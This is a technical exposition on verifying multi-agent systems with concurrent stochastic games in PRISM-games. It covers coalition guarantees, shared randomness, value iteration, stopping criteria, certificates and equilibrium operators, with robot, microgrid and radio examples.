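Checking a formula with ⟨⟨C⟩⟩ requires no assumptions about the other agents' goals, beliefs or competence, because the formula covers every strategy they could follow. The modeller only has to list the actions open to them and the effects of those actions. Once C's strategy is fixed, the other agents face an ordinary MDP, in which some deterministic strategy does at least as much harm as any other. If C's strategy withstands that one, it withstands all of them, whether the other agents are malicious, badly programmed, still learning or acting at random.

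As the robot study showed, such a guarantee can be needlessly pessimistic. The formula allows all the players outside C to work together, even if they are rivals, and to give up their own goals to obstruct C. Suppose robot 2 can park on robot 1's goal square and stay there. Robot 1 then cannot guarantee any positive probability of arriving without a crash. That is true, but it doesn't help someone choose between two navigation programs for a warehouse where no robot would do this.

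To get a more informative number, the modeller can remove the parking action, add robot 2 to the coalition, or use the equilibrium operator that Kwiatkowska and colleagues added to the logic for agents with separate goals. Each option brings back an assumption about robot 2, and the result is only as reliable as that assumption. It therefore makes sense to compute the pessimistic guarantee first and add assumptions only if it is too low.

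### An energy protocol that households could exploit

The same method can show whether participants in a system have a reason to break its rules. Chen and colleagues applied it to a protocol for small electricity networks, in which a neighbourhood uses power from local sources such as wind and sun. Hildmann and Saffre proposed the protocol in 2011 to reduce peaks in demand. Their simulations showed that it worked well as long as every household followed it.

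At each step, a manager contacts one household at random. If that household has a new job, such as a washing machine to run, it looks at the price, which rises with the number of jobs running. If the price is below an agreed limit, the household starts the job. Otherwise it starts the job only with an agreed probability. PRISM's *Microgrid Demand Side Management* includes the code for three households, with a limit of 1.5, so a household may start a job freely only if no other job is running. If another job is running, the household should start its own with probability 0.8 and otherwise drop it.

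Chen and colleagues modelled two to seven households over three days of 16 steps each, with jobs lasting one to four steps. A household running a job earns 1/*n* each step, where *n* is the number of jobs running in the network. The seven-household model has 6,241,312 states and about 19.7 million transitions. It took three and a half minutes to build and nearly 18 minutes to check.

When coalitions were allowed to ignore the price limit, single households and small coalitions could guarantee a higher expected value per member than any larger coalition could, so each household had a reason to break the rule. The earlier simulations could not have revealed this, because every simulated household followed the protocol.

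The remedy was to let the manager cancel one job per step whenever the price was above the limit. Cooperation among all the households then became the best option, and small coalitions could no longer guarantee themselves more by deviating. The papers plot both results without listing the values, so the exact gain from cheating is unclear.

The published code also casts doubt on the first result. In the papers, a coalition earns the sum of its members' values, so two members running the only two jobs earn 1/2 each, or 1 together. In the code, the pair earns only 1/2 in total. Dividing this total by the number of members makes large coalitions look worse than they are. The second result is less doubtful, because the revised code scores coalitions the same way and full cooperation still came out best.

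The revised model also treats the manager as a player outside the coalition, free to decide which job to cancel. The computed guarantee assumes that the manager makes the choice that hurts the coalition most, even if another household broke the rule. The result therefore shows that a household can't count on gaining by cheating, though it might still gain on average if the manager cancelled jobs at random.

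### Coalitions that cannot share a coin

The definition evaluates ⟨⟨C⟩⟩ by merging the members of C into one player, whose actions are lists with one action for each member. This was harmless in the energy study, because only one household decided at a time. In a concurrent game, merging assumes that the members share a source of randomness their opponents can't see, because the merged player can randomise over whole lists and separate members would need such a source to do the same.

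Suppose two members of a coalition each pick 0 or 1 while an opponent guesses. The members win if their bits match and the opponent fails to guess the common bit. If they share a coin flip that the opponent can't see, they can both pick 0 on heads and 1 on tails. Their bits always match and the opponent guesses wrong half the time, so they win with probability 1/2.

Now suppose that they randomise separately, picking 1 with probabilities *p* and *q*. They win with probability *pq* if the opponent guesses 0, and with probability (1 − *p*)(1 − *q*) if the opponent guesses 1. The product of these probabilities is *p*(1 − *p*) · *q*(1 − *q*), which is at most 1/16, so at least one of them is no more than 1/4, and the opponent can choose the corresponding guess. If each member flips a separate fair coin, they win with probability 1/4 against either guess, so 1/4 is the most they can guarantee.

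The order of the quantifiers now matters even though everyone can randomise. If the opponent must commit to its probabilities first, both members can pick the bit it is less likely to guess and win with probability at least 1/2 without randomising. Brice, Henzinger and Thejaswini (2026) analyse an equivalent game in *Dicey Games* and then add a third member. Three members win with probability 1/8 if they randomise separately and 1/2 if they all share a source of randomness.

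The members can also win with probability above 1/4 if each pair shares a random source that the third member can't see. Each source produces a random number between 0 and 1, and each member picks 1 if both numbers it sees are at least *a*, and 0 otherwise. All three pick 1 if every number is at least *a*, which has probability (1 − *a*)³. All three pick 0 if at least two numbers are below *a*, which has probability 3*a*² − 2*a*³. These probabilities are equal when *a* is about 0.347, and the members then win with probability about 0.278. The paper proves that this is optimal.

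The loss can be larger when play continues over several rounds. *Randomise Alone, Reach as a Team* (Brice, Henzinger and colleagues, 2026) describes two robots carrying an object towards a sliding door that is open on the left or the right. If the robots choose different sides, the object breaks. If they both choose the closed side, they try again. With a shared coin they always choose the same side, so they eventually get through with probability 1. With separate fair coins, in each round they get through with probability 1/4, try again with probability 1/4 and break the object with probability 1/2. Their chance of success *v* therefore satisfies *v* = 1/4 + *v*/4, so *v* = 1/3, and no other pair of separate strategies can guarantee more.

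In other games, a team without a shared coin can make up for most of the loss by taking more time. *Limit-sure Winning in Team Games without Shared Randomness* (Brice, Henzinger and colleagues, 2026) describes two robots, one of which must get through a guarded door. The guard can watch only one robot at a time, and a robot that is caught can try again, but both robots break if they cross together. If each crosses with a small probability ε in every round, they succeed with probability 1 − ε. A smaller ε brings their chance of success as close to 1 as they like, though never to 1 itself. They need 1/ε rounds on average, so with a deadline, the lack of a shared coin would again lower their chance of success.

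In *Randomise Alone*, Brice and colleagues also computed the difference for several larger games:

| Game with two team members | Separate randomness | Shared randomness |
|---|---|---|
| Meeting before a pursuer catches either member, 27 states | 0.290 | 0.500 |
| The same game on another map, 125 states | 0.348 | 0.999 |
| Robots crossing a grid in hostile wind, 16 states | 0.293 | 0.324 |
| Sending one radio packet each despite a jammer, two channels | 0.250 | 0.250 |

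The radio senders lose nothing because they can take turns, so only one of them has to pick a channel at random in any round. Each packet gets through with probability 1/2.

PRISM-games assumes shared randomness, so for a coalition of two or more agents in a concurrent game, its answer may be higher than the agents can achieve, which is the dangerous direction for an error. Assuming that the opponents share randomness makes no difference, because their most harmful response needs none. The error also doesn't affect guarantees for a single agent or safety requirements that must hold with probability 1. If a randomised joint strategy is certain to avoid danger, every joint action it might pick is safe, so the members can agree on one in advance.

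Whether the assumption is reasonable depends on the system. Brice and colleagues give the examples of sensors that lose contact when a network splits, and components that a manufacturer programs together and then ships to different places. A designer could load the same secret random numbers into each component, but an opponent who captured one component could then predict the others.

According to Brice and colleagues, the proofs for PATL made the assumption, perhaps inadvertently, although its definition did not include it. They propose a logic called IRATL, in which each coalition operator specifies whether the members randomise together or separately.

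Separate randomness also makes the calculations harder. Deciding whether a team can reach a target with probability 1 takes polynomial time if its members share randomness, but is NP-complete if they don't, so no known method is fast in every case. When members randomize separately, the probability of each joint action is the product of their individual probabilities. This makes the constraints nonlinear, unlike those in rock-paper-scissors, so linear programming alone can't solve them.

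## Computing the guarantee

PRISM-games checks a formula by working backwards from the target, because the coalition and its opponents each have infinitely many strategies and no program could try them all. In each state it solves a small matrix game, like the one for rock-paper-scissors, whose payoffs measure how good the next state would be for the coalition.

Kwiatkowska and colleagues first merge the coalition into one player and everybody else into another, as the definition of ⟨⟨C⟩⟩ requires. If a formula contains another formula, the program checks the inner one first and treats the states where it holds as having a new label.

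### A matrix game in every state

For each state *s*, the program stores a number *v*(*s*), its current estimate of the coalition's best chance of success from there. Target states get 1 and all others start at 0. For each pair of actions, *a* for the coalition and *b* for its opponents, the program averages the estimates for the possible next states:

*Z*(*a*, *b*) = sum over *s*′ of δ(*s*, (*a*, *b*))(*s*′) · *v*(*s*′)

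These numbers form a matrix game, and its value becomes the new estimate for *s*. The algorithm does this for every state, then repeats with the new estimates, a procedure called value iteration. In a turn-based game the matrix has only one row or one column, so the algorithm takes the largest or smallest entry, but in a concurrent game it has to solve a linear program.

In the corridor example, "arrived" counts as 1, "crashed" as 0, and the estimate *v* for the junction starts at 0. The matrix at the junction is

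| | Agent 2 goes left | Agent 2 goes right |
|---|---|---|
| **Agent 1 goes left** | 0.5*v* | 0.9 |
| **Agent 1 goes right** | 0.9 | 0.5*v* |

If *x* is the probability that agent 1 goes left, the linear program is to make *V* as large as possible subject to

- against left: 0.5*v* · *x* + 0.9 · (1 − *x*) ≥ *V*
- against right: 0.9 · *x* + 0.5*v* · (1 − *x*) ≥ *V*

Adding the two lines shows that *V* is at most (0.5*v* + 0.9)/2, and *x* = 1/2 achieves this. Applying the formula repeatedly from 0 gives 0.45, 0.5625, 0.5906 and 0.5977, approaching 0.6. The distance to 0.6 shrinks to a quarter with each step.

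### With and without a deadline

The first of these numbers, 0.45, is the highest probability of arriving within one round that agent 1 can guarantee. The second, 0.5625, is the highest for two rounds, and so on. If a formula has a step bound of *k*, the program therefore needs exactly *k* steps, and the result has no error except rounding. Game theorists call this method backward induction.

Without a step bound, the answer is the limit of the sequence, which the program may never reach. The limit can be irrational even when all the probabilities in the model are rational. The program therefore has to stop at some point and report an approximation. To save time, it can first search the game's graph for states whose value is exactly 0 or 1, then run the iteration only on the rest.

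Expected rewards need an extra precaution. Suppose a robot can wait without using energy or use 5 units to reach its goal, and a path that never reaches the goal counts as using infinite energy. The least energy the robot can use is 5 units. But if value iteration starts at 0, waiting appears to need no energy in total, so the estimate stays at 0. Kwiatkowska and colleagues avoid this by running value iteration twice. The first run replaces each reward of zero with a small positive one, so that waiting adds to the total, and produces an estimate at or above the true value. The second run starts from that estimate and uses the true rewards. If waiting uses 1 unit in the first run, the estimate rises from 0 to 5 in steps of 1, and the second run stays at 5.

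### Reading off a strategy

The linear program returns the probabilities *x* along with the value, so the verification tool can build a strategy while it computes. For a formula with a deadline, the tool keeps a separate set of probabilities for each state and each number of steps remaining. Without a deadline, it keeps just the probabilities from the last step of the computation, and the strategy depends only on the current state. In the corridor game, the resulting strategy is to toss a fair coin.

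These strategies have to be random, as in rock-paper-scissors. If agent 1 could not randomise, it could guarantee only 0.5*v*, and the estimate would stay at 0. Parker contrasts this with turn-based games, where the same kind of computation yields strategies that pick a single action in each state.

A second linear program, the dual of the first, gives the opponents' best probabilities. A designer can use them to see which behaviour of the other agents would be most damaging.

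### A value that no strategy reaches

The corridor game has an optimal strategy, but some concurrent games have none. The standard example is hide-or-run, which Grobelna, Křetínský and Weininger (2025), in *Stopping Criteria for Value Iteration on Concurrent Stochastic Reachability and Safety Games*, use to explain why such games are hard to solve. A runner is hiding and wants to get home dry. An opponent has a single snowball. In each round the runner hides or runs, while the opponent throws or waits:

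| | Opponent throws | Opponent waits |
|---|---|---|
| **Runner runs** | wet | home |
| **Runner hides** | home, since the snowball is gone | same situation again |

Suppose the runner runs with probability ε in every round. If the opponent throws in round *n*, it hits only if the runner has stayed hidden until then and runs at that moment, which has probability (1 − ε)ⁿ⁻¹ · ε. This probability is highest in the first round, where it equals ε. If the opponent never throws, the runner eventually runs and gets home. The opponent therefore does best to throw immediately, and the runner wins with probability at least 1 − ε. Since ε can be as small as the runner likes, the value of the game is 1.

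However, the runner has no strategy that wins with probability 1. If the runner never runs while the opponent is waiting, the opponent can wait forever and the runner never gets home. Otherwise, there is a first round in which the runner runs with positive probability, and an opponent who throws in that round hits the runner with that probability.

The formula ⟨⟨runner⟩⟩P≥1[F home] is therefore false, because by definition it requires a strategy that succeeds with probability 1. Yet the algorithm decides such formulas by comparing the value with the threshold. Both are 1 here, so it would report that the formula is true. Kwiatkowska and colleagues state this rule for all thresholds, but it can fail when the value equals the threshold and the coalition can approach that value but not reach it.

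The same problem can arise when the value is below 1. In a second version of the game, a runner who runs while the opponent waits gets home, stays put, or slips and gets wet, each with probability 1/3. The value drops to 1/2, and again the runner can get as close to it as it likes but cannot reach it.

A user can avoid the difficulty by asking for the value and then requiring slightly less. If the value is 1, the user can require 0.999, which the runner can achieve with ε = 0.001. This strategy can be slow, because against an opponent who never throws, the runner stays hidden for 1,000 rounds on average. Requirements with a deadline do not have the problem, since every matrix game has an optimal strategy. Requirements to stay safe forever, such as "never crash", do not have it either, because the player who wants to avoid a set of states always has an optimal strategy.

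With a deadline of *n* rounds, the runner can guarantee a success probability of *n*/(*n* + 1). With two rounds, for example, it runs in the first with probability 1/3 and, if still hiding, in the second with probability 1/2. This makes it equally likely to run in the first round, in the second or not at all. The opponent can throw in either round or not at all, and each choice defeats exactly one of these three plans, so the runner succeeds with probability 2/3.

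### Why small changes prove little

Like most tools of its kind, PRISM-games stops when the estimates change very little from one step to the next. In hide-or-run the estimates are 0, 1/2, 2/3, 3/4 and so on. After *n* steps the last change is 1/(*n*(*n* + 1)), but the distance to the true value is 1/(*n* + 1), which is *n* times as large. With a threshold of one in a million, a program would stop after about 1,000 steps and report 0.999, with an error about a thousand times the threshold.

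The initial graph search would identify this case because the value is exactly 1. But if the runner's door is jammed one time in ten, getting home counts as success only with probability 0.9. The graph search then no longer helps, and the estimates approach 0.9 just as slowly.

Kwiatkowska and colleagues acknowledge that their stopping rule gives no guarantee about the error in either the value or the strategy. For probabilities of reaching a target, however, the direction of the error is predictable, because the estimates approach the value from below. Stopping early therefore understates the guarantee when agent 1 wants to reach the target, which is harmless, but it makes the system look safer than it is when agent 1 is trying to minimize the probability of a crash. In the corridor game, those estimates are 0, 0.3, 0.375 and 0.394, converging to 0.4.

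One way to bound the error is to run a second iteration that starts above the true value. In the corridor game, starting the junction at 1 instead of 0 gives 0.7, 0.625, 0.6063 and 0.6016 in the first four steps. After five steps the lower estimate is 0.5994 and the upper one is 0.6004, so the true value must lie between them. The program can stop once the gap is small enough.

In other games the upper estimate gets stuck. In the version of hide-or-run with slipping, it starts at 1 and stays there. If the runner hides and the opponent throws, the runner gets home, which is worth 1. If the runner hides and the opponent waits, the game returns to the same state, where the estimate is also 1. Hiding therefore seems to guarantee 1, although a runner who hides forever may never get home. More steps of value iteration cannot correct the estimate, because each step computes the new estimate from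 the old one.

This can happen wherever the game has an end component, a set of states in which the players' joint choices can keep the game forever. The corridor game's only end components are its two final states, because every joint action at the junction has some chance of ending the game.

Grobelna and colleagues solve the problem by lowering the estimate in such a set to the best value obtainable by leaving it. In the slipping game the runner can leave only by running. Since it hides nearly all the time, the opponent's best reply is to wait, so the relevant outcome is the one where the runner runs and the opponent waits. With an upper estimate of *u* for the hiding place, this outcome is worth 1/3 + *u*/3. The algorithm therefore lowers *u* from 1 to 2/3, then to 5/9, and so on towards 1/2:

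| Step | Lower estimate | Upper estimate, uncorrected | Upper estimate, corrected |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 0.250 | 1 | 0.667 |
| 2 | 0.357 | 1 | 0.556 |
| 3 | 0.413 | 1 | 0.519 |
| 9 | 0.493 | 1 | 0.500 |

After nine steps the two estimates are less than 0.01 apart.

With several states, an opponent may be able to keep the player away from the best exit, so the algorithm lowers the upper estimates in stages. In a three-state example, it first lowers all three estimates from 1 to 0.9, the value of the best exit. It then sets aside the state with that exit, lowers the other two estimates to 0.7, and finally lowers the last one to 0.2. Grobelna and colleagues prove that the upper estimates never fall below the true values and that the gap eventually closes in every game.

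Two earlier attempts at a stopping rule had failed. Chatterjee, de Alfaro and Henzinger published one in 2009 but later found that its "upper" estimates were sometimes lower than the true value, a mistake they could not repair. *Stopping Criteria for Value and Strategy Iteration on Concurrent Stochastic Reachability Games* (Eisentraut, Křetínský and Rotar, 2019) proposed another, which never stops on some games with end components. It defined leaving an end component in terms of single actions, but in a concurrent game the definition must also cover random mixtures of actions. Křetínský also co-wrote the 2025 paper that explains this failure.

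The 2025 method covers probabilities of reaching a target or staying safe, but not expected rewards, and the paper leaves an efficient implementation in PRISM-games to future work. The numbers that Kwiatkowska and colleagues published in 2020 for properties without a deadline, including the 0.9116 for the robots, therefore have no proven error bound.

The slipping game also shows that a strategy computed from the exact value can fail. If a program uses the exact value 1/2 in the matrix, hiding with certainty is one of the optimal choices, but a runner who always hides never gets home if the opponent waits. The lower estimates avoid this mistake here, because with any estimate below 1/2 the best choice includes some running. In general, the safest course is to fix the computed strategy and check it separately. The opponents then face an ordinary MDP, for which methods with proven error bounds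 exist.

### The worst case

Even a sound stopping rule can't make the iteration fast. Hansen, Ibsen-Jensen and Miltersen (2010), in *The complexity of solving reachability games using value and strategy iteration*, proved that the number of steps needed for any useful approximation can be as large as

2 to the power *m*^Θ(*N*),

where *N* is the number of states in which play continues and *m* is the number of actions each player has there. The symbol Θ(*N*) means "proportional to *N*, up to constant factors". If that factor were 1 and each player had two actions, five states would give 2³², about four billion steps, and ten states would give 2¹⁰²⁴, a number with 309 digits. The same bounds hold for strategy iteration, the main alternative, which repeatedly improves a strategy instead of a list of values. Even with a single state in which play continues, the number of steps can grow exponentially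 with the number of actions.

Some games take as many steps as the bound allows, but none takes more, so a program could in principle run for that many steps and be sure of its answer. No computer could do this for games of realistic size. The 2025 stopping rule has the same worst case, but it lets the program finish early on easier games and prove that it has finished.

A related question is how hard it is to decide whether the value is at least some number *p*, by any method:

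| Model | Deciding whether the value is at least *p* |
|---|---|
| MDP | polynomial time |
| Turn-based stochastic game | in NP and in co-NP, so both "yes" and "no" answers have short proofs |
| Concurrent stochastic game | in PSPACE, so a polynomial amount of memory is enough, but the time may be exponential |

The method behind the last line translates the whole game into a formula about real numbers and passes it to a general decision procedure. Grobelna and colleagues say that such procedures are too slow in practice. They mention an algorithm by Oliu-Barton whose running time is only singly exponential in the number of states, but nobody had compared it with value iteration on actual models. A better worst-case running time would not show that the algorithm is faster in practice. For MDPs, value iteration is usually faster than linear programming, even though linear programming takes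 polynomial time and value iteration can take exponential time.

### Measured performance

Games that model real systems are usually much easier to solve than the worst case. PRISM-games has its own language for describing them. The user writes a module for each agent, containing variables and commands. A command consists of an action, a condition under which the action is available, and the probabilities of its effects. In a concurrent game, a command can list actions by different players, so its effect depends on all of them. The program builds the states from this description and passes the matrix games to a standard linear programming library.

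Kwiatkowska and colleagues timed the computation on a 2.1 GHz processor with 16 GB of memory available to the program. The table shows the largest version of four of their models, each with a question about expected rewards. The two step counts are for the two runs of value iteration, and the time excludes building the model.

| Model | States | Transitions | Average actions per side | Steps | Time |
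|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two robots, 24-by-24 grid | 330,626 | 23.0 million | 2.84 and 2.84 | 34 + 33 | 13 min |
| User and service providers | 714,849 | 3.5 million | 2.60 and 1.96 | 29 + 1 | 113 min |
| Futures market, 48 months | 1,972,773 | 10.4 million | 1.74 and 1.29 | 98 + 97 | 53 min |
| Aloha network protocol | 3,334,681 | 17.8 million | 1.01 and 1.00 | 362 + 279 | 69 min |

The number of states is a poor predictor of the running time. The Aloha model has more than four times as many states as the model with the service providers and needed over twenty times as many steps, yet it took less time. In nearly all its states, neither side has a real choice because the users are waiting for a random delay to end, so the matrix has a single entry and doesn't need to be solved.

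Value iteration took an average of about 2 microseconds per state per step in the Aloha model, 7 in the futures market, 34 for the robots and over 300 for the service providers, where the largest matrices have 16 rows and 8 columns. Kwiatkowska and colleagues conclude that when players have choices in almost all states, two hours are enough only for models with up to hundreds of thousands of states.

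A deadline can greatly reduce computation time. For the Aloha protocol, checking whether two users could send their messages before a fixed time took 45 seconds on a model with 2.2 million states, because the iteration needed only 23 steps.

Concurrent models are used because agents act all the time, so the figure of hundreds of thousands of states is more relevant to interacting AI agents. Two robots on a 24-by-24 grid already need most of that number, and a third would multiply the number of states by several hundred. Merging agents into a coalition adds computation, since the number of rows in each matrix is the product of the members' numbers of actions.

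Compact storage methods save time and memory by treating large groups of similar states together. They made a ten-billion-state Bluetooth model possible, but they are hard to apply to concurrent games. Value iteration for MDPs and turn-based games can often work on whole groups, because it only adds, multiplies and compares. Parker finds it unclear how to do the same for concurrent games, because they also need linear programming, which does not usually work with this kind of storage. The 2020 version of PRISM-games stores the states of a concurrent game one by one.

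### Certificates that others can check

Someone who relies on a guarantee may not want to trust the program that computed it, or to repeat an hour of computation. A certificate is extra information that makes the result easy to check. For the corridor game, three numbers are enough. Suppose agent 1 tosses a fair coin, and assign 1 to "crashed", 0 to "arrived" and 0.4 to the junction. If agent 2 goes left, the average number after one round is

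½ · (0.5 · 1 + 0.5 · 0.4) + ½ · (0.1 · 1 + 0.9 · 0) = 0.4,

and by symmetry it is the same if agent 2 goes right. Whatever agent 2 does, the average therefore stays at 0.4. Since a crash counts as 1 and no state counts as less than 0, the probability of a crash can't exceed 0.4. Each round also ends the game with probability 0.75, so play is certain to end sooner or later. Agent 1 therefore arrives with probability at least 0.6. Checking this takes one line of arithmetic for each of agent 2's actions, and the checker doesn't need to know how anyone found the numbers.

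*Towards Actionable Strategy Certificates in Stochastic Parity Games* (Baier, Cauquil and colleagues, 2026) divides the problem in the same way for more complex requirements. One part of the certificate proves that play stays in a safe region with probability at least λ. The other part is a set of rules that ensure the requirement holds with probability 1 as long as play stays there. Together they prove that the requirement holds with probability at least λ. In the paper's example, a robot must keep servicing machines in a factory but may enter a high-radiation area only finitely often. The rules list actions the robot must never take, actions it must eventually stop taking, and groups of actions from which it must keep choosing.

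Such a certificate covers many strategies. If the robot learns something new while working, it can switch to another strategy that satisfies the same conditions and keep the guarantee without solving the game again. The method for finding certificates is partly heuristic, and the implementation is a proof of concept.

These certificates apply only to turn-based games. Baier and colleagues mention related sets of rules for concurrent games, but these cover winning for certain, with probability 1 or with some positive probability, not thresholds such as 0.95. The gap matters less when one agent's strategy is fixed, such as agent 1's coin, because this leaves an MDP, and certificates for MDPs already existed. A second certificate, with agent 2's coin fixed, can show that agent 1 has no better strategy. If "arrived" has value 1, "crashed" 0 and the junction 0.6, the average stays at 0.6 whichever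 corridor agent 1 takes. In hide-or-run, a certificate for a suitable fixed strategy of the runner can establish any guarantee below 1, but none can establish 1 itself.

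## Equilibria: properties of agents with different goals

Kwiatkowska and colleagues use a game between two users of a shared radio channel to show how the outcome depends on what the users want. Each user has one message to send and enough energy for a single transmission, and in every step each user either transmits or waits. A user who transmits alone always succeeds. If both transmit in the same step, their signals interfere and each message gets through with probability *q*.

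Suppose each user only wants its own message to get through. If user 1 transmits first and user 2 transmits second, both messages get through with probability 1. Neither user can do better by changing only its own strategy, so this is a Nash equilibrium. Swapping the order gives another.

Now suppose each user wants to be one of the first to get a message through. A user who waits while the other transmits is certain to fail, whereas transmitting at the same time succeeds with probability *q*. Both therefore transmit immediately, and each succeeds with probability *q*. If *q* is 0.3, both would do better by tossing a coin for the first turn, because each would then succeed half the time. But the loser of the toss would gain by transmitting anyway, so the agreement would not hold.

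### From Nash equilibrium to social welfare

A strategy profile σ is a Nash equilibrium if, for every player *i* and every alternative strategy σ′ᵢ,

*u*ᵢ(σ) ≥ *u*ᵢ(σ with σ′ᵢ in place of σᵢ),

where *u*ᵢ is player *i*'s expected payoff. In a zero-sum game, the equilibria are the pairs of optimal strategies, so they all give the same value. In other games the definition admits some odd profiles, and verification researchers narrow it in several ways.

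A Nash equilibrium can depend on an empty threat. Suppose two robots meet at a doorway, and robot 2's strategy is to ram robot 1 if robot 1 goes first. Robot 1 does best to give way, so robot 2 never rams it, and these strategies form a Nash equilibrium. But carrying out the threat would damage robot 2 as well. A subgame-perfect equilibrium excludes such threats because its strategies must form an equilibrium from every state of the game, not just the initial one.

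Another problem is that a game without a deadline may have no exact equilibrium, as in hide-or-run, where the runner has no optimal strategy. Kwiatkowska and colleagues therefore accept an ε-Nash equilibrium, in which no player can gain more than ε by changing its own strategy alone. For the goals they consider, such an equilibrium exists for every ε above 0.

A game can also have several equilibria with very different payoffs. In the stag hunt, a standard example in game theory, cooperation pays well but only if the others cooperate too. In the version that Kwiatkowska and colleagues use, player 1 faces a coalition of two. Each cell gives player 1's payoff and then the coalition's:

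| | Coalition does not cooperate | Half the coalition cooperates | Whole coalition cooperates |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Player 1 does not cooperate** | 2, 4 | 2, 2 | 2, 0 |
| **Player 1 cooperates** | 0, 4 | 4, 6 | 6, 9 |

Neither side gains by changing its strategy alone when nobody cooperates, which gives payoffs of 2 and 4, or when everybody cooperates, which gives 6 and 9, so both outcomes are equilibria. In a third equilibrium, player 1 cooperates with probability 4/9 and the whole coalition with probability 1/3, which again gives 2 and 4 on average. A social-welfare equilibrium is one with the highest total payoff, which here is 15, when everybody cooperates. If the numbers are costs, such as time or energy, a social-cost equilibrium is one with the lowest total.

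### An operator for two goals

Kwiatkowska, Norman and colleagues (2018), in *Equilibria-based Probabilistic Model Checking for Concurrent Stochastic Games*, added an operator for equilibria to rPATL. The formula ⟨⟨C:C′⟩⟩max≥*x*(P[ψ₁] + P[ψ₂]) divides the players into two coalitions. C wants to make ψ₁ as likely as possible, and C′ wants the same for ψ₂. The formula is true in a state if the coalitions have a subgame-perfect social-welfare equilibrium in which the two probabilities add up to at least *x*. Some examples:

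- ⟨⟨usr₁:usr₂⟩⟩max≥2(P[F sent₁] + P[F sent₂]): both users get their messages through with probability 1.
- ⟨⟨usr₁:usr₂⟩⟩max=?(P[¬sent₂ U sent₁] + P[¬sent₁ U sent₂]): what is the total if each user wants to be one of the first? The answer is 2*q*.
- ⟨⟨rbt₁:rbt₂⟩⟩min=?(R[F goal₁] + R[F goal₂]), with a reward of 1 for each step: what is the total expected time for two robots to reach their goals, if each wants to minimise its own?

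The threshold applies to the total of the two agents' success probabilities, so a requirement of at least 1.5 allows one agent to succeed with certainty and the other only half the time. To ensure that each agent succeeds with probability at least 0.9, a user can require a total of at least 1.9, since neither probability can exceed 1. This requirement may reject an acceptable system, such as one where both probabilities are 0.92.

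### Solving a game with two payoffs

The algorithm resembles the one for guarantees, but it stores two numbers for each state, one for each coalition, so it builds two matrices instead of one. It then looks for the equilibrium with the highest total payoff in the game defined by these matrices, and uses the two coalitions' payoffs as the new numbers for the state.

The radio game with a deadline of two steps shows how this works. With one step left and neither message sent, both users transmit, because waiting means certain failure, so the payoffs are *q* and *q*. With two steps left, the matrices are

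| | User 2 transmits | User 2 waits |
|---|---|---|
| **User 1 transmits** | *q*, *q* | 1, 1 |
| **User 1 waits** | 1, 1 | *q*, *q* |

There are three equilibria. In two of them, the users take turns and both succeed. In the third, each user tosses a fair coin and succeeds with probability (1 + *q*)/2. The algorithm discards the third because the users' total probability of success is lower. If equilibria have the same total, PRISM-games picks the one that is best for player 1 and, if there is still a tie, the one that is best for player 2. Here each user does equally well in the two remaining equilibria, so the choice is arbitrary.

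Once one coalition's result can no longer change, the algorithm stops solving matrix games and treats the rest as an MDP in which all agents work towards the other coalition's goal. Helping doesn't affect the first coalition's result and gives the highest total. The computed equilibrium therefore assumes that a robot that has reached its goal will help the other robot if it can, although a real robot might stay where it is.

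Without a deadline, the method also requires that, whatever the players do, play reaches with probability 1 a point where neither result can change any more. Kwiatkowska and colleagues show what can go wrong without this condition, using a game in which two players take turns to stop or continue. Whoever stops succeeds with probability 1/4 and the other succeeds with probability 3/4, so each would rather let the other stop. If only one step remains, the player whose turn it is has to stop. If two remain, that player continues and leaves the other to stop. Each extra step switches which player has the advantage, so the computed pair alternates between (1/4, 3/4) and (3/4, 1/4) instead of converging. The program tests for convergence by comparing the sum of the two values, which is always 1 here, so the test would not detect the problem.

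The radio game without a deadline also violates the condition, since both users can wait forever. Kwiatkowska and colleagues changed some of their models to satisfy the condition, and report that it did not limit their case studies.

Choosing the best equilibrium in each state does not always give the best equilibrium of the whole game. Suppose two players play one round of the prisoner's dilemma and then the stag hunt. In the prisoner's dilemma, each gets 3 if both cooperate and 1 if neither does, while a player who defects alone gets 4 and leaves the other with 0. The algorithm works backwards and always assigns payoffs of 6 and 9 to the stag hunt. Defecting in the first round does not change these payoffs, so both players defect, for a total of 1 + 1 + 15 = 17. But the players could also agree to cooperate in the stag hunt only if both cooperated in the first round. Defecting would then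 gain a player 1 in the first round but lose at least 4 in the stag hunt, so both would cooperate throughout, for a total of 3 + 3 + 15 = 21. This is also a subgame-perfect equilibrium, because neither player cooperating is an equilibrium of the stag hunt too. In their 2022 overview, Kwiatkowska and colleagues therefore describe the equilibria that the method finds as locally optimal.

### More than two coalitions

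With only two coalitions, a modeller has to assume that agents on the same side will cooperate. *Multi-player Equilibria Verification for Concurrent Stochastic Games* (Kwiatkowska, Norman and colleagues, 2020) removed this restriction with an operator ⟨⟨C₁:…:Cₘ⟩⟩ for any number of coalitions, each with its own goal.

With three players, the outer loop stays the same, but the game in each state is much harder to solve. The equilibrium conditions for two players are linear once we know which actions each player uses with positive probability, but for three players they are nonlinear, because each player's expected payoff contains products of the other two players' probabilities. The program therefore goes through every possible selection of actions, uses a constraint solver to rule out those that cannot give an equilibrium, and passes the rest to a nonlinear optimiser.

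Their example is an investment game. Three players have €10 each and may invest €0, €5 or €10. The total is multiplied by a factor *f* and shared equally, so player *i*, who invests *k*ᵢ, makes a profit of

(*f*/3) · (*k*₁ + *k*₂ + *k*₃) − *k*ᵢ.

If *f* = 2, each euro invested returns only two thirds of a euro to the investor, so the only equilibrium is for everyone to invest nothing. If all three invested everything, each would make €10, but any of them could do better by investing less.

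For *f* = 3, the paper lists two equilibria, one where everybody invests everything and one where nobody invests. By its own formula, however, every profile is an equilibrium, because each player's profit equals the sum of the other two players' investments and so doesn't depend on the player's own choice. The best equilibrium has a total profit of €60 and requires all three players to invest everything, even though each could keep their money without reducing their own profit.

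### Testing an equilibrium as a guarantee

A formula with ⟨⟨C⟩⟩ requires a strategy that works against every strategy of the other players. A formula with ⟨⟨C:C′⟩⟩ only requires that a suitable pair of strategies exists. The stag hunt shows how much this matters:

| | Player 1 | Coalition |
|---|---|---|
| Payoff in the best equilibrium | 6 | 9 |
| Highest payoff it can guarantee | 2 | 4 |
| Payoff if it cooperates fully and the other side does not cooperate | 0 | 0 |

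If player 1 follows its part of the best equilibrium and the coalition does not, player 1 gets less than it could have guaranteed. Assuming that either the whole coalition cooperates or none of it does, cooperation is worthwhile for player 1 only if it believes the coalition will cooperate with probability above 1/3. The corresponding threshold for the coalition is 4/9. The Nash condition ensures that a player does not gain by deviating, but it does not limit the harm to others. If the coalition stops cooperating, it loses 5 and player 1 loses 6. A faulty or malicious agent may well accept such a loss.

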